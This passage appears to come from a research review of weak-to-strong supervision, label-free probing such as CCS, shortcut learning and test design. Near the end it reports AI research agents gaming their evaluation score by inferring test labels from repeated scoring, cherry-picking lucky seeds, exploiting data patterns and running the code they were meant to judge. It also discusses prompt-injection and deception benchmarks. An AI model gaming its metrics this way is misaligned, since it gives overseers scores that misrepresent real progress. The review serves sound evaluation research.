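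#### Telling the student how good its judge is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tries to use the model's knowledge of its judges. During training, each prompt describes the judge who will evaluate the answer. Afterwards, the prompt describes a better judge than any used in training.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward also gave credit for agreeing with wrong answers, and the amount depended on how suggestible the judge was. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, almost the same as before training. Models trained with accurate descriptions of the judge, and then told that it wasn't suggestible at all, accepted an average of 21.6%. Six of these nine training runs worked well and three failed. Training with shuffled descriptions didn't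 help.

A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant. When the prompt then asked for an unbiased article, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without the labels. The original model, before training on the slanted articles, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, so the labels undid only part of the damage from bad supervision.

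Harris and colleagues built the judges, so they knew how bad each one was. Human supervisors would have to describe their own reliability on each item, and they would overstate it where they are confidently wrong. A model could also learn to predict what people think an excellent judge would say.

#### How far this weakens experiments with small models as teachers

Imitation saliency doesn't affect the gain claim, since the students in the 2023 experiments did outperform their teachers. It undermines the likeness premise, because a small model is probably easier to improve on than a human supervisor. The results are therefore probably too optimistic, but by an unknown amount. Performance gap recovered fell almost to zero when the label was included in the question, but a label that a model can read is easier to copy than a human judgement it has to predict. The ranking of methods may not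 carry over to human supervision either, because the confidence term's success on the original tasks depended partly on the teachers' mistakes being hard to copy.

Burns and colleagues suggest using eight- or nine-year-old children to supervise strong models. Adults without specialist knowledge would also work, if they labelled questions for which experts have trusted answers. Researchers could have a small model with the same accuracy label the same questions, train students of several sizes on each set of labels, and count how many mistakes each student copies, relative to a comparison model. If larger students copied more of the human mistakes than smaller students did, but fewer of the small model's, most existing weak-to-strong results would be too optimistic about human supervision.

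An easier experiment would keep the small teacher but first train the student to predict thousands of the teacher's answers on unrelated tasks. Researchers could then run the usual experiment and measure how much of the gain remained. The control would be a student first trained on another small model's answers to the same questions, so that any difference came from familiarity with this particular teacher.

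## Shortcuts and salient features that pass for the intended concept

A student can learn the supervisor's opinion instead of the intended concept, but it can also learn any other feature that usually accompanies the right answer, such as good comments in the example of the 1,000 functions. *Surface transfer* is a good test score that depends on such a feature. Researchers can detect it by breaking the link between the feature and the right answer while leaving the task unchanged. If accuracy then falls, the student was relying on the feature.

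Suppose the feature points to the right answer on a share *r* of yes-or-no test items. A student follows the feature on a share *s* of the items, picked at random, and works out the rest with accuracy *a*. Its score is:

score = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

The table gives the scores when *a* is 90%.

| Student follows the feature on | Feature right 90% of the time | 80% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
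| No items | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half the items | 90% | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| All items | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

The three students look identical when the feature is right 90% of the time. Their scores diverge at 50%, where the feature carries no information, and diverge further at 10%, where it usually points to the wrong answer. The 80% column is deceptive because a researcher who saw a score of 80% or 85% on new data might blame the small drop on unfamiliar material.

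A stronger shortcut can raise a model's score on ordinary test data while lowering it on unbiased data. In a vehicle-recognition experiment, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) increased the strength of the link between a vehicle's colour and whether it was a bus or a truck from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same link, but the score for trucks fell by 21% on unbiased images.

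### A search for truth that found an opinion

Label-free elicitation can also use a probe instead of labels that the model writes itself. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a well-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). The researchers add "Yes" to each question to make one text and "No" to make another, and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone doesn't give the answer away. They then fit a probe that assigns each text a probability of being true, written *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". For each question, the probe tries to minimise:

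loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term rewards confidence, because a probe could otherwise make the first term zero by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 when a question has an even number of words, and do the reverse otherwise. The two always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, as it would be for a perfect truth probe. The theorem doesn't show that a simple probe can represent every such property, or that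 training would find it. But it does mean that a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found truth. What the probe finds depends on other things, including which features the model represents most strongly.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probe was meant to detect whether each review was positive. One version of the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. CCS mostly learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. So did two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and a method that sorts the activations into two clusters. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations still contained information about the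 review's sentiment.

A subtler version had less effect. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods mostly still gave the right topic.

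Even the conclusion that the probes learned Alice's opinion goes slightly beyond the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the prompt with her explicit opinion contained the word "positive" or "negative" both in her opinion and in the answer to be judged. A probe that only detected whether the two words matched would give the same results. A failed test can show that the student didn't learn the intended concept, but like a successful test, it may not show what the student did learn.

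Farquhar and colleagues doubt that better consistency rules would solve the problem, because a model predicting internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were later more than 95% confident that CCS won't directly help with aligning AI systems, and 70% confident that the wider family of label-free consistency methods won't either.

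Weak labels rule out some of these alternatives. If the teacher's labels are unrelated to Alice's opinion, a student can't fit them by predicting her opinion. But labels can't rule out a feature that fits them, and neither can the confidence term that helped many of the 2023 students, because that term rewards confident predictions whatever feature they come from.

### Three conditions missing from ordinary test sets

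Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets make both label-free and easy-to-hard methods look better than they are. In those sets, no feature is more salient than truth, the training data contain equal numbers of true and false examples, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets each lacking one of these properties.

| Difficulty | Data | Task | What the researchers changed or added |
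|---|---|---|---|
| Salient feature | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Pick the correct one of two solutions | A professor's endorsement, extra punctuation or a different tense, given to one solution at random |
| Salient feature | Political statements (LIAR) | Judge whether a statement is true | A second label for political leaning, uncorrelated with truth |
| Salient feature | Comments on news sites (Civil Comments) | Judge whether a comment has one trait, such as toxicity | A competing trait, such as sexual explicitness |
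| Lopsided training data | School mathematics | Rank correct solutions above wrong ones | Between 0% and 100% of training solutions correct |
| Lopsided training data | Computer commands (Ctrl-Z) | Rank safe sequences above malicious ones | 50%, 99% or 100% of training sequences safe |
| No answer | School mathematics mixed with political opinions | Be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions | Opinions that nobody can mark right or wrong |

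All the methods used Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained and that answered without writing out their reasoning. Three methods relied on prompts, which were zero-shot, contained randomly labelled examples, or were "bootstrapped" by using the model's own labels as examples over several rounds. The probes included a random one, CCS, PCA, and the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on simple statements about numbers. One new method combined the CCS loss with training on the easy statements. A second pooled the predictions of 128 or 256 probes, weighted by their agreement with one another or by their accuracy on the easy statements.

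The two ceilings were a prompt with correctly labelled examples and a probe trained on correct labels. For the political opinions, the prompt used the label "indeterminate" and the probe used a target of 0.5.

The comparison slightly favoured the label-free probes. A probe of this kind separates the examples into two groups but doesn't identify which group is the true one, so the researchers chose whichever assignment gave the better test result. In a hard alignment case, the supervisors would need another way to choose.

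#### A feature more salient than truth

When a professor endorsed one of the two solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation, and within 2 points with a changed tense. None of the changes affected the mathematics. The tense change serves as a control, showing that rewriting the solutions did little harm in itself.

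Some of the large drop may reflect reasonable trust in an expert. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so someone who couldn't do the sum would be sensible to believe one. In these data the professor was right only half the time, but a method without labels could not detect that. The drop is still a failure for supervision, since these methods are meant to recover a model's knowledge when the experts are wrong.

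The other two collections already contained a competing feature, so none had to be planted. When the prompt asked about the political leaning of the LIAR statements, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the truth labels, as they should. When it asked whether the statements were true, the answers from every method except the pooled PCA probes still matched the leaning labels better. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in the news comments, every method except the bootstrapped prompt gave answers that matched toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness. Neither method was an exception in both collections.

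A model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether a politician's claim about a budget is true, which leaves it little to go on except the tone. The ceilings matter because if a probe trained on correct labels can't do the task either, the failure shows a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for the wrong feature.

#### Lopsided training data

When every training solution was wrong, CCS and PCA did about as well as with balanced data, or better. In theory, CCS should fail in this case. The texts that call a solution true are all false, and the texts that call it false are all true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference in the last word. When every training solution was correct, both methods did significantly worse, as expected. The theory predicts failure in both cases, so the reasoning must be incomplete.

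The computer commands were harder. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, and only with the larger model. The imbalance couldn't affect that probe because it wasn't trained on those sequences. The label-free methods had done poorly even with balanced data. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a post on the same work by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, attributes their poor performance partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were of similar length, so a probe that sorted them by length would not separate the two.

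The commands may also contain an unintended shortcut. They come from an earlier experiment in which a weaker model sometimes replaced a suspicious command with its own. As a result, 58% of the safe sequences include at least one command from the weaker model, but none of the malicious ones do. A classifier could raise its score by recognising the weaker model's style. There is no evidence that any method did this, but it would be easy to check by repeating the test without the sequences that include the weaker model's commands.

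#### Questions without an answer

To measure overconfidence, Canavan and colleagues compared how widely each method's scores were spread on the two kinds of question. *V*ₘ and *V*ₒ are the variances of the scores on mathematics and on opinions, and *d* is the difference between the two average scores:

relative confidence = ½*V*ₘ / (½*V*ₘ + ½*V*ₒ + ¼*d*²)

A method gets a value of 1 if it separates right from wrong mathematics solutions and gives every opinion the same middling score, and 0.5 if its scores are distributed identically on both kinds of question. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an area under the curve above 0.8. If the average score is the same for opinions and mathematics, a value of 0.6 means that the standard deviation of the opinion scores is still 82% of that of the mathematics scores.

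Relative confidence can also be low because a method merely distinguishes mathematics from politics, which makes *d* large. CCS failed in this way, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to their unrealistic mixture of subjects. The bootstrapped prompt failed in a more worrying way. It ranked the mathematics well but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervisor who didn't already know that the political questions had no right answer would probably have mistaken its confidence for knowledge.

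#### What the tests leave open

No method did well on all three difficulties. The new ideas helped only sometimes, and a published technique for removing salient features from the activations made no noticeable difference when the professor's opinion was present.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, and they say their selection of methods is not exhaustive. They also didn't consider a model that deliberately interferes with attempts to elicit its knowledge. Their easy-to-hard evidence comes mainly from probes trained on one very simple kind of statement. A wider range of easy examples might rule out more shortcuts, though adding other simple datasets made little difference in early trials on the altered mathematics problems.

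### Reward models away from home

Le and colleagues tested weak-to-strong fine-tuning on six collections of human or AI preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each collection, they followed the usual weak-to-strong procedure with an 8-billion-parameter student. They then tested both models on new pairs from the same collection and on the other two collections in the same category, which neither model had seen during training.

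The researchers report three measures, all in percentage points:

- home gain = student's home accuracy − teacher's home accuracy
- away gain = student's away accuracy − teacher's away accuracy
- net transfer = away gain − any points by which the student fell below its teacher at home

These are easier to interpret than the extreme PGR values from the same experiments. The table shows four of the more troubling results. In the SEAM method, the strong model writes reasons for and against each response and the weak model picks the label. ANCHOR, the researchers' own method, penalises the student for moving its internal activations far from those of the pretrained model.

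| Student and method | Home collection | Home gain | Away collection | Away gain | Net transfer |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen, SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | Anthropic Harmless | −8.49 | −8.49 |
| Qwen, ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | 0.33 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.61 | −2.61 |
| Llama, ordinary training | Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | RAIL | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama, SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | Anthropic Helpful | 9.95 | −5.72 |

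The first student is the clearest case of a model that does well on data like its training data but poorly on other data. On the familiar data, it was the most accurate of the four students that Le and colleagues trained with different methods, so anyone choosing a method by that score would have chosen this one. On Anthropic Harmless, it was right only 55% of the time, while its teacher was right 64% of the time.

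The last row shows why the researchers subtract losses on the kind of data the student trained on. This student made a large gain of nearly 10 points on new data, but it became almost 16 points worse than its teacher on familiar data. The subtraction treats a point lost on familiar data as equal to a point gained on new data. That is a judgement about priorities, and a developer who cared only about new data could reasonably judge by the gain alone.

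Failures like these weren't typical of ordinary weak-to-strong training. In 24 out-of-distribution tests of that method, the student beat its teacher in 22, tied in one and fell short by 0.04 points in the other. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* therefore gives more support to the claim that students outperform their teachers than its title suggests.

Beating a teacher can mean little when both models do badly. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful and its teacher 53.0%. The longer response is the preferred one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer response would have beaten both models, even though net transfer was positive.

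#### Whether the shortfall is surface transfer

Accuracy can fall on a new collection because the student relied on a shortcut or because the new labels follow a different standard. The six collections differ in their prompts, response styles and annotator preferences. HelpSteer3, for example, uses graded human preferences, while UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's ratings. A student that had perfectly learned one group's idea of helpfulness would be less accurate on labels from another group. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

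On average, ordinary students scored 6.37 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the away collection. A strong model trained on correct labels from the home collection scored 5.22 points below that same model. Weak supervision therefore accounts for only 1.15 points of the students' shortfall, and about four-fifths of it would have occurred with perfect labels.

ANCHOR reduced the part due to weak supervision to 0.23 points and was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that training on weak labels pulls the student towards features peculiar to the home collection. Simpler restraints, such as stopping training early, also helped somewhat. The student that stayed closest to the pretrained model did not perform best, because too strong a penalty prevented it from learning the task.

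### New data with the old shortcut

An out-of-distribution test, which uses data drawn differently from the training data, can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. For example, the preferred response is longer in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness collections, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in the harmlessness ones. A student that simply chose the longer response would do better than chance on every helpfulness collection, so testing it on those collections would not expose the shortcut. It would do worse than chance on the harmlessness collections, but the task there is also different.

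Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs that picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Scans from a second hospital might look quite different but still show the tubes, so the model could pass a test on them and then miss collapsed lungs in undiagnosed patients.

Many popular tests of generalisation seem unable to reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. When researchers compare a large number of models, the ones that do better on familiar data usually also do better on unfamiliar data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions that a test must meet to reveal reliance on a shortcut, and showed that such a test shouldn't produce a strong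 correlation of this kind. Most of the leading tests they examined do produce one. Accuracy on the line in these tests may therefore show only that the shortcuts still work in the new data, not that shortcuts rarely matter.

Averages can also hide a failure. Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are often more accurate on differently distributed test data too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of similar examples within widely used tests where this correlation breaks down. The correlation across the whole test came partly from mixing examples where the shortcut helps with examples where it hurts.

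The choice of training data matters as much as the choice of test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes experiments with coloured digits in which colour went with the label in two sets of images and against it in a third. Ordinary methods did well on the first two sets and badly on the third. When the researchers added another set in which colour went against the label, the worst result came much closer to the typical one. The third set was therefore a severe test only while colour went with the label in all the other sets.

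The most useful test changes the suspected feature a great deal and everything else as little as possible, because a bigger overall change in the data isn't always more informative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) sorts the possible outcomes by the size of the change. With small changes, such as the rebuilt version of ImageNet, scores on old and new data rise and fall together. Larger changes make more features misleading, so the scores tend to stop moving together. In extreme cases, nearly every feature that was useful in training misleads, and a student will probably fail regardless of what it learned.

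### Whether planted features are a fair test

In another of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues ended every prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed". The label-free methods tended to sort the reviews by that word, and sentiment accuracy fell to 50%. They concede that anything so drastic is unlikely to occur in real data, and few real collections of film reviews have a random opinion from Alice attached to each review. A critic could say that these experiments show only that a method fails when somebody sets out to make it fail.

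One such failure is enough to refute a general claim, though. If a method is supposed to find truth because truth has a special logical structure, it shouldn't find a planted word such as "banana" instead. Planting a feature also lets researchers know exactly how it relates to the right answer, which they rarely know with natural data. Planting one doesn't guarantee failure, as the small effect of tense shows.

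Naturally occurring features are a stronger reply. Political leaning and toxicity were already in the data, and they misled nearly every method. Farquhar and colleagues also tried three reasonable prompts asking whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true, with no planted features. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and better with one that asked for literal, carefully researched answers. This difference would be odd if the methods were simply recovering knowledge stored in the model, and nobody could have told which prompt to use without correct answers to check against.

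The critic is right that planted features can't show how often a method would go wrong in ordinary use. An opinion that appears in every prompt and is right exactly half the time is close to the worst case, and with a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was as clear. Planted features can still refute a claim that a method always works and show which of two methods is easier to mislead. To estimate how often a method fails in ordinary use, researchers need natural data with more than one set of labels.

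### Controls for surface transfer

The basic control is a *decorrelated test set*, in which the suspected feature predicts the correct answer half the time. For length, researchers could select pairs so that the better response is longer in half of them. A second set in which the feature is usually wrong would be even more sensitive. To check that the new items aren't simply harder, researchers should also test the model on items with a comparable but irrelevant edit, such as a change of tense, and test a model trained on correct labels for decorrelated examples.

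In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers could use training data in which the feature matches the correct label for 90% of items, then test the teacher, the student and the ceiling on three test sets where it matches for 90%, 50% and 10%. If the student and the ceiling both lose accuracy as the match rate falls, the training examples themselves probably encouraged the shortcut. If only the student does, the teacher's labels are the more likely cause.

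The results for each group of items should appear separately, since overall accuracy can hide failures on a small group, as it did with the hidden backdoors. Liu and colleagues report both average and worst-group accuracy for their remedy of retraining students on confident examples. On the bird images, it improved average accuracy by a relative 7% and worst-group accuracy by 21%. On the images where age usually indicates gender, worst-group accuracy improved slightly less than average accuracy, so the average gain can either understate or overstate the gain for the worst group.

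*Competing labels on the same inputs* test whether the student learned what the supervisor asked for. Each text needs two uncorrelated labels, such as truth and political leaning in the LIAR dataset. Researchers train or prompt the model for one label, then for the other, and score its answers against both each time. If the answers barely change with the request, the feature most salient to the model is determining them. This is stronger evidence than a single low score, which could also result from a task too difficult for the model.

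*Lopsided training data* should include the proportions expected in use. A method for detecting sabotage should be trained on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples are harmless, then tested on equal numbers of harmless and sabotage examples so that both count equally. *Unanswerable questions* should resemble the answerable ones in subject and style, since a method could otherwise pass by recognising which source a question came from. Mathematics problems with a missing quantity would be better than questions about political opinions.

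Researchers need several target datasets, including at least one in which the likely shortcuts stop working. They should choose these datasets before comparing methods, because a person or an automated research system that tunes a method to one test can select for the shortcuts in it. For each target, they should report results for the teacher, the student and a strong model trained on correct labels from the home data, along with the score of any obvious crude rule, such as picking the longer response.

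## Methods chosen by their test scores

Researchers who develop a weak-to-strong method usually try many versions and report the one with the highest test score. That score is probably too high, because the winning version was likely lucky on that test as well as good. This selection casts doubt on the repetition premise, which is that the method would do equally well on tasks and models not used to develop it.

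In a hypothetical comparison of 100 methods, the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and every method produces a student whose true accuracy is 72%, so the true PGR is 0.6. The table shows the average score of the top-scoring method, assuming the methods' errors are independent and the teacher's and ceiling's scores are exact.

| Test items | Standard error of each score (points) | Best of 100 scores | PGR of the winner |
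|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 3.2 | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 77.0% | 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 74.5% | 0.73 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 72.8% | 0.64 |

On a 200-item test, the highest-scoring method appears to have closed the whole gap. On a new test it would score 72% on average, like the other 99.

When several methods are equally good, the one with the highest test score looks better than it is by about 1.0 standard errors if there are 4 methods, 1.8 if there are 16, 2.5 if there are 100 and 3.2 if there are 1,000. The number of methods therefore matters less than the size of the test.

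Real methods differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the methods' true accuracies, and *e* the standard deviation of the errors they don't share:

real share of the winner's lead over the average = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If *s* is 1 point and *e* is 2 points, a fifth of a method's apparent lead is real. The highest-scoring of 100 methods would appear 5.6 points better than average but would be only 1.1 points better.

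Hu and Tang also measured the effect, using small Qwen models that rewrote the instructions in their own prompts. The models wrote four versions at a time and kept a version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. After the first round, most of the rewrites made the models worse.

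Selection can also lead to a worse method. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that was looking for a formula to fit some data. Within eight minutes it had one that accounted for 96% of the variation in the development data and 59% in hidden data that required extrapolation. It kept trying to improve the development score and ended up with a formula that did worse on the hidden data.

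A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the winning method relies on a shortcut that works throughout the dataset. Trying many methods makes it more likely that one of them will rely on such a shortcut.

### Holding back a model and half the tasks

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they scored students against correct labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4, out of this work.

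This makes their best-known result more credible. The confidence term's large gain in median PGR on the language tasks was for the largest student, GPT-4, which they had held out during development, so they can't have tuned the term to that model's quirks. But the median covers all 22 datasets, including those used in development, so tuning to those datasets could have raised it. A separate median for the half not used in development would be a cleaner estimate.

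The safeguard supports the claim about the method only for similar models and tasks. GPT-4 shared its general architecture and pretraining data with the smaller models, and the held-back tasks, like the rest, were yes-or-no questions from public datasets. On reward modelling, a different kind of task, the confidence term helped very little.

### Nine agents searching for a method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for methods. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code.

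The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Half of the test splits came from the same collections as the training data, and the other half from two other collections. The agents had no correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time.

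Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If someone picked the best of 1,000 equally good attempts, a true PGR of 0.23 could look like 0.97 only if each measurement had a standard error of about 0.23. That error would be very large unless the teacher and the ceiling were close together, and the researchers chose these models partly because the gap was substantial. But 0.97 is still the score the agents were trying to raise. Wen and colleagues say that unlimited scoring turned the test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods.

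One inventive method, which had a PGR of 0.93, fitted a CCS probe to the student's activations and gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed. It used the teacher's labels to determine which of the probe's two groups was the "true" one.

#### Moving the methods to other tasks

The researchers then tested two of the agents' best methods on judging mathematics answers and programs. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second, which relied on the student's zero-shot predictions, scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

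The 0.94 is better evidence for the method claim than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the method on mathematics. Even the 0.47 is about double what the best human-tuned method achieved on code. However, the researchers kept the methods' components fixed but adjusted their settings for each new subject. If they used correct answers to do this, nobody could do the same in a hard alignment case. A stricter test would keep the settings fixed too.

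The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a different chat preference dataset. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based partly on the strong model's preferences, and uses these estimates to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect the method failed because they asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two responses, which gave too weak a signal.

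Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies it as one that had reached 0.78, not the one that reached 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work at production scale. It also changed the model, the data and the training system at the same time, so it can't show which change caused the failure.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

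The agents found several ways to raise PGR without learning anything from the teacher:

- *Patterns in the data.* The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. In the code task, the agents could work out which solutions came from the same model, and some models' solutions were right more often than others'.
- *Lucky runs.* One agent trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model, and used it to train the next generation.
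- *Information in the score.* By changing their predictions and watching the PGR, agents could infer some of the test labels.
- *Running the programs.* Agents wrote tests for the programs they were supposed to judge, and used the results as their answers.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted them, and when they changed the setup to prevent one, the agents found others.

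Running a program is a good way to find out if it works, but it uses neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge, so the resulting PGR is not evidence about weak supervision.

The patterns in the data are the most troubling because some of them also held in the out-of-distribution test, which for the code task consisted of harder problems from the same collection. If the same models wrote the solutions to both the easy and the hard problems, an agent that recognised a reliable model's solutions would do well on both. Adding more test items would not reveal this. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing the result on new ones. They had already restricted the main search to chat preferences, which seemed harder to exploit, and kept the other two tasks to check transfer.

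### Agents that reduce known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a similar search with more safeguards. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. No weak teacher supplied the labels, so these were not weak-to-strong experiments, but they are useful here because they tested winning methods in several ways.

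For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed, as a fraction. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any score fails to improve. The agents submitted trained models, not predictions, and never saw the test questions. They also had to describe the method before training, and couldn't change the description after seeing the result.

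According to a summary by Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap. Chen and colleagues note that such a figure is "biased upwards" because it comes from the best of about 150 methods. They also compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, and the best agent method did better on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, so the comparison partly measures the advantage of many attempts.

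#### A held-out benchmark, audits and larger models

The researchers held out a further benchmark for each failure, and the agents never learned which one. For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents did more than fit the benchmarks they were working on.

The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a validation set for that choice. The final test was Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, holds conversations with the model under test and tries to provoke the failure. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

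In another of their experiments, each team of agents had only one benchmark to improve. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two benchmarks the team had not seen. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but on average their best methods barely changed the results on the others. This is unusually direct evidence against inferring the method claim from a high score on the test used in the search.

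The researchers also audited methods from different places in the rankings. The scores below are for three-turn conversations, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

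The benchmarks helped rule out poor methods, but the method that scored highest on them did hardly better in the audit than one with a middling score. With only four methods for each of two failures, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit levels off. If it does, the small models may not have been able to become much safer, or the benchmarks may no longer have measured anything relevant to the audit.

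#### What the checks could miss

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general ability, but they explain that their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is much harder to explain all ten that way, even though the experiments used the same 200 prompts. The winning methods probably did reduce general ability, so the abstract's statement that the agents preserved general capability is too strong.

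In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 attempts, and it needs to be confirmed with a different kind of evaluation.

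### When repeated testing does little harm

Repeated use of a test doesn't always inflate scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and reward modelling. The agents submitted up to several hundred models for scoring, but the models' scores stayed close to their results on data the agents had never used.

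The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, so luck could have affected the scores only slightly. The agents also couldn't see those examples. In the April study, by contrast, the agents worked directly with the test questions and chose a prediction for each, which made the scoring much easier to exploit.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe briefly, and that a short description can't contain much information about a particular test. They had one agent summarise each winning method in 32 tokens, roughly a line of technical shorthand. A new agent then had to recreate the method from that summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new model did about as well as the original or better.

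They also made some agents overfit on purpose by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on other data. New agents, this time working from summaries of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce the result in all 38 of those cases and in 6 of the other 64.

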